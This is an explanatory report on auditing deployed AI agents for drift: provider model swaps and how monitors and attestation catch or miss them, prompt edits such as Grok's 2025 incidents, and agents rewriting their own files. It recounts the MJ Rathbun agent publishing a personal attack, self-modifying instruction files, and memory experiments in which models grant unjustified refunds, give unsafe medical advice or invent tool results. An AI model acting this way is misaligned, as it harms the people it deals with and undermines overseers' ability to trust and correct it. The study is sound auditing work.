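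Results on live services are harder to judge because nobody outside the provider knows whether a model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities on 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes; two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. None of the 37 was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. OpenAI's labels varied constantly when Ristea and Mavroudis collected them the following spring, so most new labels may not mark a lasting change in the output. However, the alarm threshold in the earlier study was strict enough to miss small shifts.

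Border inputs raised eight alarms across 53 endpoints in 23 days. One alarm matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog showing that the company had redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

For some of the most widely used models, neither cheap method works as published. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed providers in March 2025 and found that Anthropic returned no log probabilities. Anthropic's newer models now also reject a temperature of zero. An auditor of an agent that runs on one of these models has to use the more expensive comparisons of text.

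### When only some requests go to another model

A provider can also send a fraction of requests to a substitute model, to save money or to cope with heavy traffic. The auditor then sees a mixture of replies from the two models, which looks more like the advertised model as that model's share of requests grows. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of a large Llama model's replies with replies from a quantised version, model equality testing detected the substitution only about 5 per cent of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate.

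Partial substitution affects a larger share of an agent's runs than of its calls, because each run makes many calls. If the restocking agent calls the model 15 times a night and a tenth of all calls go to another model, that other model handles at least one call on 1 − 0.9^15, or 79 per cent, of nights.

Honest providers also make detection harder, because they serve the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore test whether the replies fit any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, rather than a single reference. They reason that a different setting makes the whole batch slightly unusual, while a substitute model adds a few very unusual replies.

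The test has three steps. First, the auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and scores each reply by measuring how surprising its tokens are under that model, subtracting the amount expected under the model, and dividing the result by the standard deviation. Second, the auditor picks the temperature at which the scores in the batch add up to nearly zero, which removes most of the effect of settings. Third, the auditor counts the replies that still score above 3. In one of the four test conditions, more than seven such replies out of 200 would flag the endpoint. This threshold keeps false alarms at or below about 5 per cent for every configuration on the list.

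On 26 ordinary endpoints that the researchers treated as honest, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent substitution in 13 of 16 settings. But when the previous release of the same model came from the developer's own platform and wrote long replies, the test almost never detected it, even if it answered a quarter of the requests. This failure should worry an agent's auditor, because a quiet update is more like a swap between successive releases than a swap between unrelated models. The test also requires the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on GPT or Claude models.

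### A provider that hides the change

All these tests depend on the provider treating the auditor's requests like anyone else's. Many tests repeat fixed prompts or well-known benchmark questions, so a provider that wants to hide a change might recognise these requests and use the original model only for those. It could also return less information or make testing more expensive. From September 2025, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models required at least 16 tokens of output through OpenRouter, which raised the price of one-token checks. Chauvin and colleagues report the restriction but don't suggest that OpenAI meant to prevent monitoring.

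Ristea and Mavroudis describe a harder case, in which the provider adjusts the new model until it matches the old one on the tests the provider expects. Sending more requests of the same kind wouldn't help. The auditor can make concealment more difficult by using varied prompts that resemble the agent's normal work, and a provider that treats auditors differently risks leaving detectable inconsistencies. Still, Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method reliably catches a determined provider.

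A model can behave differently under test without any intention to deceive. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, send flagged requests to another model, and a monitor that only sends "x" would never trigger them.

### Proof of which model ran

An auditor can get much stronger evidence if the provider cooperates. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider share the random seed behind each reply, so that a verifier can check whether a trusted copy of the model would have chosen the same tokens. More than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly when the model is unchanged, which makes deviations easy to detect, and 300 tokens were enough to identify 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly. If the model is closed, though, only the provider and anyone it gives access to will have a trusted copy.

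An auditor can use hardware attestation to check whether software has changed since the audit. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The measurement is typically a hash, a short code that would almost certainly differ if anyone changed the software. The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one recorded at the audit.

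According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the attestation report from an NVIDIA Hopper chip shows that the chip is genuine and running in its confidential mode. That doesn't identify the model, so the provider would have to include the weights and serving software in the measurement and give auditors a way to verify the expected codes. Even then, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out, attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is harmless. Attestation would also register every security patch as a change.

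Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Cai and colleagues found that total output for a small Llama model fell by less than 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests, but by 15 per cent with one request at a time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead for a 70-billion-parameter model near zero.

Adoption has been slower. Chips with the necessary features are on sale, but the main use the survey describes is keeping models and user data private in the cloud. In May 2026 Ristea and Mavroudis wrote that the key-management infrastructure for attesting AI systems at commercial scale did not yet exist. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation built on these GPUs doesn't extend to other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and that customers must trust the chip maker.

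A cryptographic proof would remove that need for trust. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, a kind of sealed record that reveals nothing about the weights. It then sends a reply with a proof that the committed model produced it. Earlier systems were far too slow; Karvonen and colleagues cite one that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Song's prototype, from November 2026, checks only a random sample of the computation, and its commitment also covers the provider's hidden prompts. Producing a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time, and an ordinary processor verified proofs of the same size in about ten milliseconds.

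With Song's proof, too, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the tokens, and still pass at the default setting. Lowering that limit from half to a tenth means that proving takes about 6.6 times as much work. The default would rule out a complete replacement of the restocking agent's model, but it wouldn't reliably detect that another model had produced a third of the tokens.

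### From a changed model to a broken limit

An alarm from any of these methods means that something changed, but the change is often harmless. In December 2025, the monitor run by Leshin and colleagues flagged a provider called Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. Another provider set off an alarm at nearly every check. *KBF* (2026) reports that one test could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model. If the wholesaler suspended the restocking agent at every such alarm, it would run out of stock unnecessarily.

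A test sensitive enough to detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect many changes that don't affect whether the agent stops at 400 units. The auditor can use a cheap monitor to decide when to re-examine the agent, but only a test of the agent's orders can establish whether it still keeps to its limits.

The monitor checks only the provider's side, so the agent can change without triggering an alarm. If an employee changes "400" to "4,000" in the system prompt, the model's reply to "x" stays the same. The auditor could send the agent's full prompt instead of "x", since Chauvin and colleagues found that longer prompts detect changes about as well as short ones. But that prompt includes the agent's notes, which change every night, so the monitor would raise an alarm every night too. It makes more sense to test the model with a frozen copy of the prompt and separately compare the live files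 with the certified ones.

Attestation could also cover part of the deployer's side. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how trusted hardware can prove to an outsider that a program is running unmodified. For the restocking agent, the proof could cover the ordering tool and its monthly limit. But if the hardware measures only what the wholesaler loads at launch, the proof won't cover an instruction file that someone edits later or a note that the agent later writes to itself.

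## What happens when an agent's instructions are edited?

Somebody at the wholesaler can rewrite the model's instructions while the provider still serves the same model that the auditor tested. The edit takes a minute and applies from the next run. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a changed system prompt can alter an AI's behaviour quickly without a full update. Most such edits are routine maintenance by staff, and some agents can make them too.

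### Three reasonable edits

Under its certified prompt, the restocking agent keeps 40 products between 200 and 400 units and then stops. Suppose three employees each change one thing over one spring.

| Bound at the audit | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target: 200 to 400 units of each product | "Keep at least 200 units, and more where demand may rise" | Two products sold out during a promotion |
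| Cap: the ordering tool refuses to exceed $50,000 a month | The tool now reads the monthly limit from the instruction file | Finance changes the budget often and doesn't want to call a developer each time |
| Stopping point: stop once every product is within the band | "Use any time left to look for savings, and note leads for tomorrow" | The agent needs only 4 of its 20 minutes |

After the first edit, no amount of stock is clearly too much, because demand may always rise. The second edit keeps the cap at 50,000 but moves it into a file the agent can write to, so the cap holds only if the agent leaves that line alone. After the third, the agent always has something left to do, and it uses its notes to continue each night's search the next night. The only original bound still in force is the scheduler's 20-minute limit on each run.

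The agent is now configured as an open-ended agent. Whether it would buy 3,000 units of one product to get a supplier's discount depends on the model and its notes, since agents sometimes keep pursuing an old objective after someone changes the prompt. Repeating the auditor's 200 simulated nights would flag the purchase only if the auditor kept the old pass mark, because buying 3,000 units doesn't breach the new prompt.

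A careful manager could have approved each edit separately. A reviewer can see the combined effect much more easily by comparing the current text and settings with the certified ones than with last week's version.

### Grok's prompt in 2025

The clearest public example of a prompt edit changing a running system involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the prompt of the bot that replies to posts, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. xAI called the change unauthorised and a violation of its policies, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

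Whoever changed Grok's prompt had bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and have a team watch for problems around the clock. The company had given the same explanation for an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources (The Decoder, 2025).

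Grok's instructions changed by another route late on 7 July, when an update to code upstream of the bot restored old instructions that xAI had deprecated. The update was live for 16 hours before the bot went offline. xAI apologised for the bot's behaviour, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see how the behaviour changed. In the statement that Willison quotes, the company blamed three lines. One contained the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two, which many reviewers would probably have let through, were instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and to reply "just like a human".

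In May, xAI announced checks meant to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review. In July, the text arrived through a software update, much as new defaults can reach an OpenClaw installation without anyone editing its settings file. To catch both kinds of change, an auditor needs a copy of the prompt as the model receives it.

Both explanations come from xAI itself. The episodes show how quickly an edit can change a system's output, but Grok was a chatbot replying to posts, so they aren't evidence that an edit made a bounded agent open-ended.

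### A line that passed weeks of tests

An edit can also do damage even after a company has tested it. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make Claude Opus 4.7, a new and rather wordy model, more concise. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions.

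While investigating user complaints, Anthropic ran more ablations with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and the company removed the line on 20 April. Anthropic says the line had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

Two earlier changes had also caused complaints. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March and reversed this on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of any session that had once been idle for over an hour. The three changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like general but inconsistent degradation, and Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first.

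None of the three affected Anthropic's API, so a monitor that queries the model directly, like the one Chauvin and colleagues built, would have had nothing to detect while the agent got worse.

A 3 per cent drop is small, and it affected how well the agent worked rather than what goals it pursued. But an edit about length made the agent worse at coding, so an auditor who retests only the behaviour an edit is meant to change could miss its side effects. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model. If a change might make the agent less capable, the company also adds a trial period and a gradual rollout.

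### Good behaviour that depends on one line

Deleting an instruction from an agent's prompt can matter as much as adding one. Suppose a model often fails to mention obstacles to its work, such as a missing file, until someone adds an instruction to report them. An auditor who then tests the agent is testing the model and the instruction together, so if the deployer later deletes the instruction, the omissions may return.

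If a wholesaler's stock database fails, the restocking agent should report the failure instead of ordering from old figures. If the agent reports failures only because of one sentence in its prompt, anyone tidying the prompt can remove that behaviour without noticing.

Willison reports that Anthropic recently shortened Claude Code's system prompt by 80 per cent, and that lists of things not to do can reduce the quality of results from the latest models. A deployer who acts on this when moving to a new model would probably delete prohibitions first, and the auditor may have relied on some of them.

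The auditor can look for such lines before issuing a certificate by ablation, which means deleting one line at a time and testing the agent again. If a prompt has 60 lines and each deletion needs 200 simulated nights, the auditor has to run 12,000 nights. This would still miss two lines that support the same behaviour, because the behaviour disappears only if both are deleted. Testing all 1,770 pairs would take 354,000 nights. It is more practical to identify the lines that set limits or require the agent to report something, and to test those thoroughly.

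### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An OpenClaw agent can also change its own SOUL.md. According to *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis based on OpenClaw's source code, the program inserts the file's sections into the system prompt every time it calls the model, so an edit can affect anything the agent does once the program loads the new version.

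How much agents modify themselves seems to depend on the model. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents. They used four models and three starting versions of SOUL.md, which ranged from unconditional trust in others to mandatory verification. The tendency to self-modify varied substantially between models, and the strictest version of the file inhibited it.

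The agents stored what they picked up on Moltbook in SOUL.md and in new text files, logs, Python code and skill files, so a deployer who watched only SOUL.md would have missed some of the changes. Liu and colleagues conclude that interacting on Moltbook may not make agents less safe. But they measured safety as resistance to attacks, so an auditor can't tell from their result whether the agents began to pursue anything new.

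### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an agent that may have rewritten its own instructions published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software developer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a minor performance improvement that was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice. The agent behind the account called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw.

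Shambaugh investigated the agent in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog. According to GitHub's records, the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack, of about 1,100 words, 8 hours after it started. Shambaugh considers this pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. The pattern doesn't show what instructions the agent had when it started.

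The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. In their account, which The Shamblog quotes, they supervised the agent very little. They had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific open-source software, and to set up and manage its own scheduled reminders for almost everything. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication, and that their only reaction to the complaints was "you should act more professional".

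The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and The Decoder says it is still unclear why. The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This makes it harder to tell which model wrote the post, or to test whether that model would write it again.

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Under "The Only Real Rule", the agent was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game".

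*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the default SOUL.md used in its experiments with an April 2026 release of OpenClaw. Several of Rathbun's lines are blunter versions of lines in that default. But the default also has instructions to be careful with anything public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt, and Rathbun's file has neither. OpenClaw may have changed its default between February and April, but if Rathbun's file started from a similar text, the operator or the agent had deleted the lines most relevant to publishing an attack on someone.

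Shambaugh leaves open who wrote the file and whether anyone ordered the attack. He puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the post without instruction, review or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a person was pretending to be an agent. If the agent acted alone, the operator may have written a combative file and paid little attention to the consequences, or the agent may have made the file more combative by repeatedly editing it.

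Some lines in the file contain mistakes that suggest a human wrote them, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", and the operator has a reason to play down their own part. Other lines read like AI-generated text, and the operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. The agent spent time on Moltbook early on and could have picked up material there. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote several lines and the agent added or changed others.

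Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked to see the history of the SOUL.md file. A version history could show when each line appeared, but it might not show who wrote it if the operator and the agent saved their changes under the same account. A deployer who wants to be able to tell later who wrote each line should give the agent its own account.

Rathbun's operator asked it from the start to look for work across many projects and schedule itself, with no end point. That makes it a poor example of a bounded agent becoming open-ended, even if it did rewrite its own file. Self-editing may have changed how the agent reacted when somebody got in its way, but without an earlier version of the file to compare, nobody can show that it drifted.

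### How much depends on the file

Experiments disagree about how much a file like SOUL.md changes an agent's behaviour, so it may not explain the attack. Wilson and colleagues ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Among agents with the same model but different SOUL.md files, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words. An agent whose file was written to make it argumentative used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent. Average length ranged from 96 to 216 words when the model was varied, and only from 66 to 93 when AGENTS.md was varied.

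These differences are large partly because the files specified them. The agent that averaged 9 words had instructions to speak rarely. The scheduled message that woke these agents also included an instruction to engage according to their SOUL.md personality, which the agents in the model comparison didn't receive. The experiment had only one agent per condition, so it can't show how much two identical agents would have differed. It also measured style, so it provides little evidence about whether an edit would make an agent exceed a limit.

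*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without a file describing their character. The researchers placed 13 agents, each running Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, alone on a simulated island for 30 hours without a task. A read-only file, SOUL.md, described them as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The agents climbed hills, stacked blocks into towers, laid out patterns on the ground and invented versions of basketball and bowling. Five more agents ran without SOUL.md and with a system prompt cut down to little more than the location of their files and the address of the simulated world. The researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities between the two groups.

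Changing the model and its coding software made a more obvious difference. Five agents running GPT-5.5 in Codex and five running Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code had the same SOUL.md as the original 13, but they took up far fewer activities. Only one of the ten reported reaching the island's highest point.

With only five agents, the comparison without SOUL.md could easily miss a moderate effect. It also relies on the activities that the agents recorded in their memory files, so it wouldn't show whether they pursued each one for longer or more persistently. In every condition, the software sent a message asking the agent to continue whenever it stopped. For an auditor interested in open-endedness, that message may matter more than the persona, because it removed the stopping point with or without SOUL.md.

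The two results are compatible because Wilson and colleagues added instructions to behave in ways the model wouldn't have chosen by default, while Cloos and colleagues removed a description of things that Opus 4.7 apparently does anyway. No model would know to keep stock between 200 and 400 units without being told, so deleting those numbers from the restocking agent's prompt removes information it can't replace. Deleting "be careful with the company's money" might have no effect on the current model's behavior and a large effect on the next one's. In the Rathbun case, the same model might have written a similar post with the default file.

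### Scoring edits automatically

An agent that edits its files every night soon produces more changes than anyone wants to read. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, propose a way to score each edit by whether it makes a skill file show more or less of a particular trait. Their example is the tendency to seek sensitive data, such as passwords. Their method has three steps:

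1. An embedding model converts the file before and after the edit into two lists of 4,096 numbers that represent its meaning. The program scales each list, treated as a vector, to length 1.
2. The program subtracts the "before" vector from the "after" vector and scales the difference to length 1. Call the result d.
3. It calculates the score d · w + b, where w is the direction associated with the trait and b is a constant.

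The researchers learn w and b from edits labeled on a scale from −1 (strongly protects data) to +1 (strongly seeks data). They use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small.

Suppose the file were represented by two numbers instead of 4,096, and an edit moved it from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). The difference is (0.2, −0.2), which becomes (0.71, −0.71) after scaling. If w is (0.3, −0.1) and b is zero, the score is 0.71 × 0.3 + 0.71 × 0.1, or about 0.28. The positive score means the edit made the file more data-seeking, and reversing the edit would score −0.28.

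Leshin and colleagues tested this on 68 pairs of files. They used 63 public skill files as the "before" versions and created synthetic "after" versions that clearly increased or decreased data-seeking. For five of the files, they created one version of each kind. They predicted each pair's score using a model fitted to the other 67 pairs.

| Method | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Signature rules, which look for suspicious combinations of words | 63.2% |
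| Embedding difference and trait direction | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge | 100% |

The embedding method got six pairs wrong, all with scores close to zero. The signature rules had trouble with context, since a file can mention credentials in order to protect them, and no rule applied to 14 of the edits. The frontier model made no mistakes, so the case for the embedding method is its speed and consistency. It always gives the same score for the same files, and an auditor can inspect the fixed direction used to compute that score. Leshin and colleagues accept that a language model may be the better choice when a high-stakes or irreversible action depends on the score.

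All three results come from edits that the researchers designed to change the trait. They acknowledge that most real edits are harmless, but this test doesn't measure how often each method would flag a harmless one. That rate could decide whether the method is usable. Suppose 10 of 1,000 edits are harmful, and a reviewer program catches 91 per cent of them but also flags 9 per cent of the harmless ones. It would raise about 98 alarms, and only about 9 would be correct.

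The researchers also ran the system on a working Hermes agent, where it gave its highest score to an edit that let a skill log in to remote machines and set up virtual machines. This is encouraging, but only a single observation with no measured error rate.

They tested only one trait, and none of the restocking agent's three edits has much to do with sensitive data. The wholesaler would need to learn a direction for something like "removes a limit" from its own labelled examples. Even then, changing "400" to "4,000" might barely change the embedding. The method also scales every difference to length 1, which discards the size of the change, so a corrected typo and a complete rewrite start with equal weight.

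This scaling causes another problem when edits accumulate. Leshin and colleagues suggest adding up the scores of successive edits to estimate how far a skill has moved. But if an agent makes the same change in ten small steps instead of one, all in roughly the same direction, the total will be about ten times as large. Scoring the current file against the certified one avoids this.

The wholesaler has only a few files to check, so it can probably afford to have a language model compare them with the certified versions every night and report any missing limits. If the check runs before the agent starts, the wholesaler can restore the certified file before the agent places another order. If it runs afterwards, the agent may already have spent a night looking for discounts and saved notes about them, and restoring the file doesn't remove those notes.

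## Can memory alone change what an agent pursues?

The restocking agent could collect notes about discounts even if nobody edited its instruction file. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such notes can change an agent's choices a great deal while the model and prompt stay the same. It is less clear whether the agent then pursues a new goal or just finds a shortcut to the old one, and how often such changes happen outside tests.

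### How a past success becomes a habit

An agent that learns from experience repeats a short cycle:

1. The agent finishes a task, and the software stores the situation, the agent's actions and the outcome. The outcome may be a test result, a customer's rating or a manager's comment.
2. When a similar task arrives, the software retrieves the records that resemble it and copies them into the prompt.
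3. The model tends to imitate the actions that worked, and the software stores the new outcome as well.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) write the cycle as θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), where θ is the parts of the agent that can change, τ is the steps it took on a task, and r is the feedback it received. The updated agent, θ′, therefore depends on the feedback, which may reward something slightly different from what the deployer asked for.

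Suppose the restocking agent gets a bulk discount on 10 of its first 100 nights, and a manager praises it for 8 of them. On the other 90 nights it tops up the shelves and stops, and the manager praises it once. If the agent saves only the nights the manager commented on, its memory holds nine successes, eight of them with a discount. The prompt still includes the instruction to keep 200 to 400 units of each product and stop. But because people seldom praise an agent for stopping on time, nearly all the examples next to that instruction are about saving money.

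### Experiments on 2025 models

Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 programming problems for three rounds and distilled its attempts into strategies and lessons. This raised the share of problems it solved from 46 to 60 per cent.

The researchers then sent the model 160 requests for malicious code, with and without those lessons in the prompt. With the lessons, its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and harmful completions rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The remaining quarter of the replies counted as neither, probably because the code was irrelevant or incomplete.

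The lessons came from ordinary programming work, so it is surprising that they had any effect on how the model responded to requests for malware. However, the researchers changed more than the memory. The prompt with the lessons also told the model to use them to help complete the current task, and the researchers did not compare it with a prompt containing irrelevant text of the same length. Some of the fall may come from that instruction or from the longer prompt.

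For another experiment, closer to a business agent's work, the researchers wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a new query and a memory of six past interactions, three successful and three unsuccessful. In one case, a customer asked about the exchange policy. According to the memory, refunds had succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time, while explaining the policy had succeeded 2 per cent of the time. The agent refunded the customer's latest order without explaining the policy.

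Shao and colleagues tested seven leading models and used another model to judge the answers. In one run, the judge found unsafe answers in 14 of the 40 cases for GPT-5, 23 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A human judge disagreed on at most two cases per model. When the memory was empty, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer.

This control is good evidence that the records caused the bad decisions. But the service prompt already defined a successful interaction as one with a satisfaction score of at least 90, and the agent justified the refund by calling success its "primary directive". A high score was its goal before it had any memories, and the records only showed it the most reliable way to get one. Without them, the models apparently tried to earn a good score by answering the question.

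This is in some ways worse for an auditor than a new goal, because the gap between what the company measured and what it wanted was already in the prompt during the audit, and tests with an empty memory would not have revealed it.

The models resisted more when the stakes were high. Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers in all ten service cases and in none of the ten finance cases. When a user with a gunshot wound asked whether to go to hospital, it told them to call emergency services, although that kind of advice had poor ratings in the records. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Shao and colleagues think that obvious danger triggers a model's safety training. Buying too many units of a product, like giving an unnecessary refund, isn't obviously dangerous, so safety training would probably do little to restrain the restocking agent.

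The researchers wrote the memories in these 40 cases by hand. They also let a customer service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B build up its own memory over 100 simulated interactions, and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and that it associated refunds with high ratings from then on. An auditor who had tested it five times, up to round 50, would have seen no sign that this was coming.

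This experiment is the closest to drift in real use, but it is a single run of one older model, and one query changes the result by ten percentage points. It is also hard to tell how realistic the simulated customers were. The evaluator prompt printed with the experiment is for a sales test in which the seller gets a high score only by lying about a drone.

Memory may also make an agent less honest about failure. The researchers gave 30 tasks that needed a tool to GPT-4.1 and disabled the tools. The model invented a result in 60 per cent of the tasks when it had no memory and in 70 per cent when it had a memory of about 1,300 earlier plans. The difference of three tasks could easily be chance, though Qwen3-Coder's rate rose by the same amount.

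### Newer models

Liu and colleagues ran a similar 40-case test on 11 newer models. For five of those models, the table shows the percentage of unsafe answers without and then with the biased memories.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Thinking) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
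| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Kimi K2 | 60 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 40 |

Ten of the 11 models were susceptible. The service cases are the most convincing, because those ten models went from giving unsafe answers at most 10 per cent of the time to at least 90 per cent. The sales cases are weaker evidence, because the same models gave unsafe answers 40 to 80 per cent of the time with no memory.

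Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers with or without memory, so memory doesn't inevitably make agents unsafe. But in a separate test, agents wrote and stored a tool for one task and could reuse it on a similar but more sensitive one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reused it unsafely in 40 per cent of 25 cases.

If the two sets of 40 cases are comparable, a newer model can be better or worse than its predecessor. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 23 unsafe answers and Sonnet 4.5 gave none, while OpenAI's GPT-5 gave 14 and GPT-5.2 gave 25. Anthropic has since announced the retirement of Sonnet 4.5, so a wholesaler who chose it for its resistance would have to test the replacement for the same quality.

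*MemEvoBench*, by Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), tests how the problem develops over time. They gave nine models a mix of correct and misleading memories, asked three rounds of related questions and added each answer to the memory. In some runs, simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful answers. In those runs, the unsafe rate rose from about 75 per cent in the first round to 88 in the third, according to the paper's table (its text gives 71.6 for the first round). Without this feedback, it rose from 76 to 80 per cent.

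By the third round, biased feedback had added about eight points. Some of the rest of the rise came from the questions, which probably got harder. Even with no memory, Qwen3-32B went from 50.5 per cent unsafe answers on requests for advice in the first round to 66.7 per cent in the third. On tasks with tools, the two models that Xie and colleagues also ran without memory were about as unsafe as they were with it. Memory made a clear difference on the advice questions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round rate of unsafe answers was 27.3 per cent without it and 67 per cent with it.

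The most recent models tested were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5, which *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated as personal assistants to a fictional user. The agents did ordinary tasks involving the user's emails, calendar and finances. After being told whether they had completed a task, they could change how they stored and retrieved memories. The researchers then froze each agent and compared it on safety tests with a copy that had never updated itself.

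In 240 tests of agents that had changed their memory, the agents failed 89 times (37.1 per cent) and their twins never failed. Those figures exaggerate the difference, because an automated search had rewritten the tasks to find cases where the updated agent failed and its twin didn't. Across all the candidate tests the search tried, including those for agents that had rewritten their instructions or tools, the updated agents failed 32.2 per cent of the time and their twins 24.3 per cent, a gap too large to be chance. But the search was looking for failures throughout, so neither rate estimates how often an agent would fail in ordinary use.

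The memory failures in Das and colleagues often happened because the agent saved a fact or a rule without recording when it applied. The restocking agent could similarly shorten "order 600 units before the Christmas promotion" to "order 600 units" in its notes. One bad summary is enough to cause this, even if no manager praises the wrong thing.

### Restoring the prompt but keeping the notes

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) argues that restoring an earlier version of the agent after the wholesaler notices a change may fail if the rollback comes late or doesn't go deep enough. Tallam divides an agent into five layers: the model's original training, its later safety training, the agent's self-description (a file such as SOUL.md), its memory, and any changes it makes to its own weights. An edit to the self-description affects what the agent saves to memory, so part of the edit's effect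 remains there after the file is restored. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem.

To compare the layers, Tallam multiplies how often a layer changes by how strongly it affects behaviour and how hard it is to reverse, then divides by how easy it is to observe (plus 0.05, to avoid dividing by zero). For memory, this gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.65 / 0.6, or about 0.61. The self-description scores only 0.02, because anyone can read the file and restore it. Tallam chose the inputs to illustrate the argument and didn't measure them, so the scores aren't evidence for it.

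The evidence for the ratchet comes from a small experiment. GPT-4.1 mini gave advice on five risky decisions, such as whether to deploy a barely tested software fix to production. Its original self-description contained instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty, while the edited one contained instructions to be quick and decisive. GPT-4.1 then rated each answer from 1 to 7 for how strongly it showed the edited style.

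| Self-description | Memory | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Empty | 2.0 |
| Edited | Empty | 7.0 |
| Edited | Notes saved under the edited description | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | The same notes | 5.4 |

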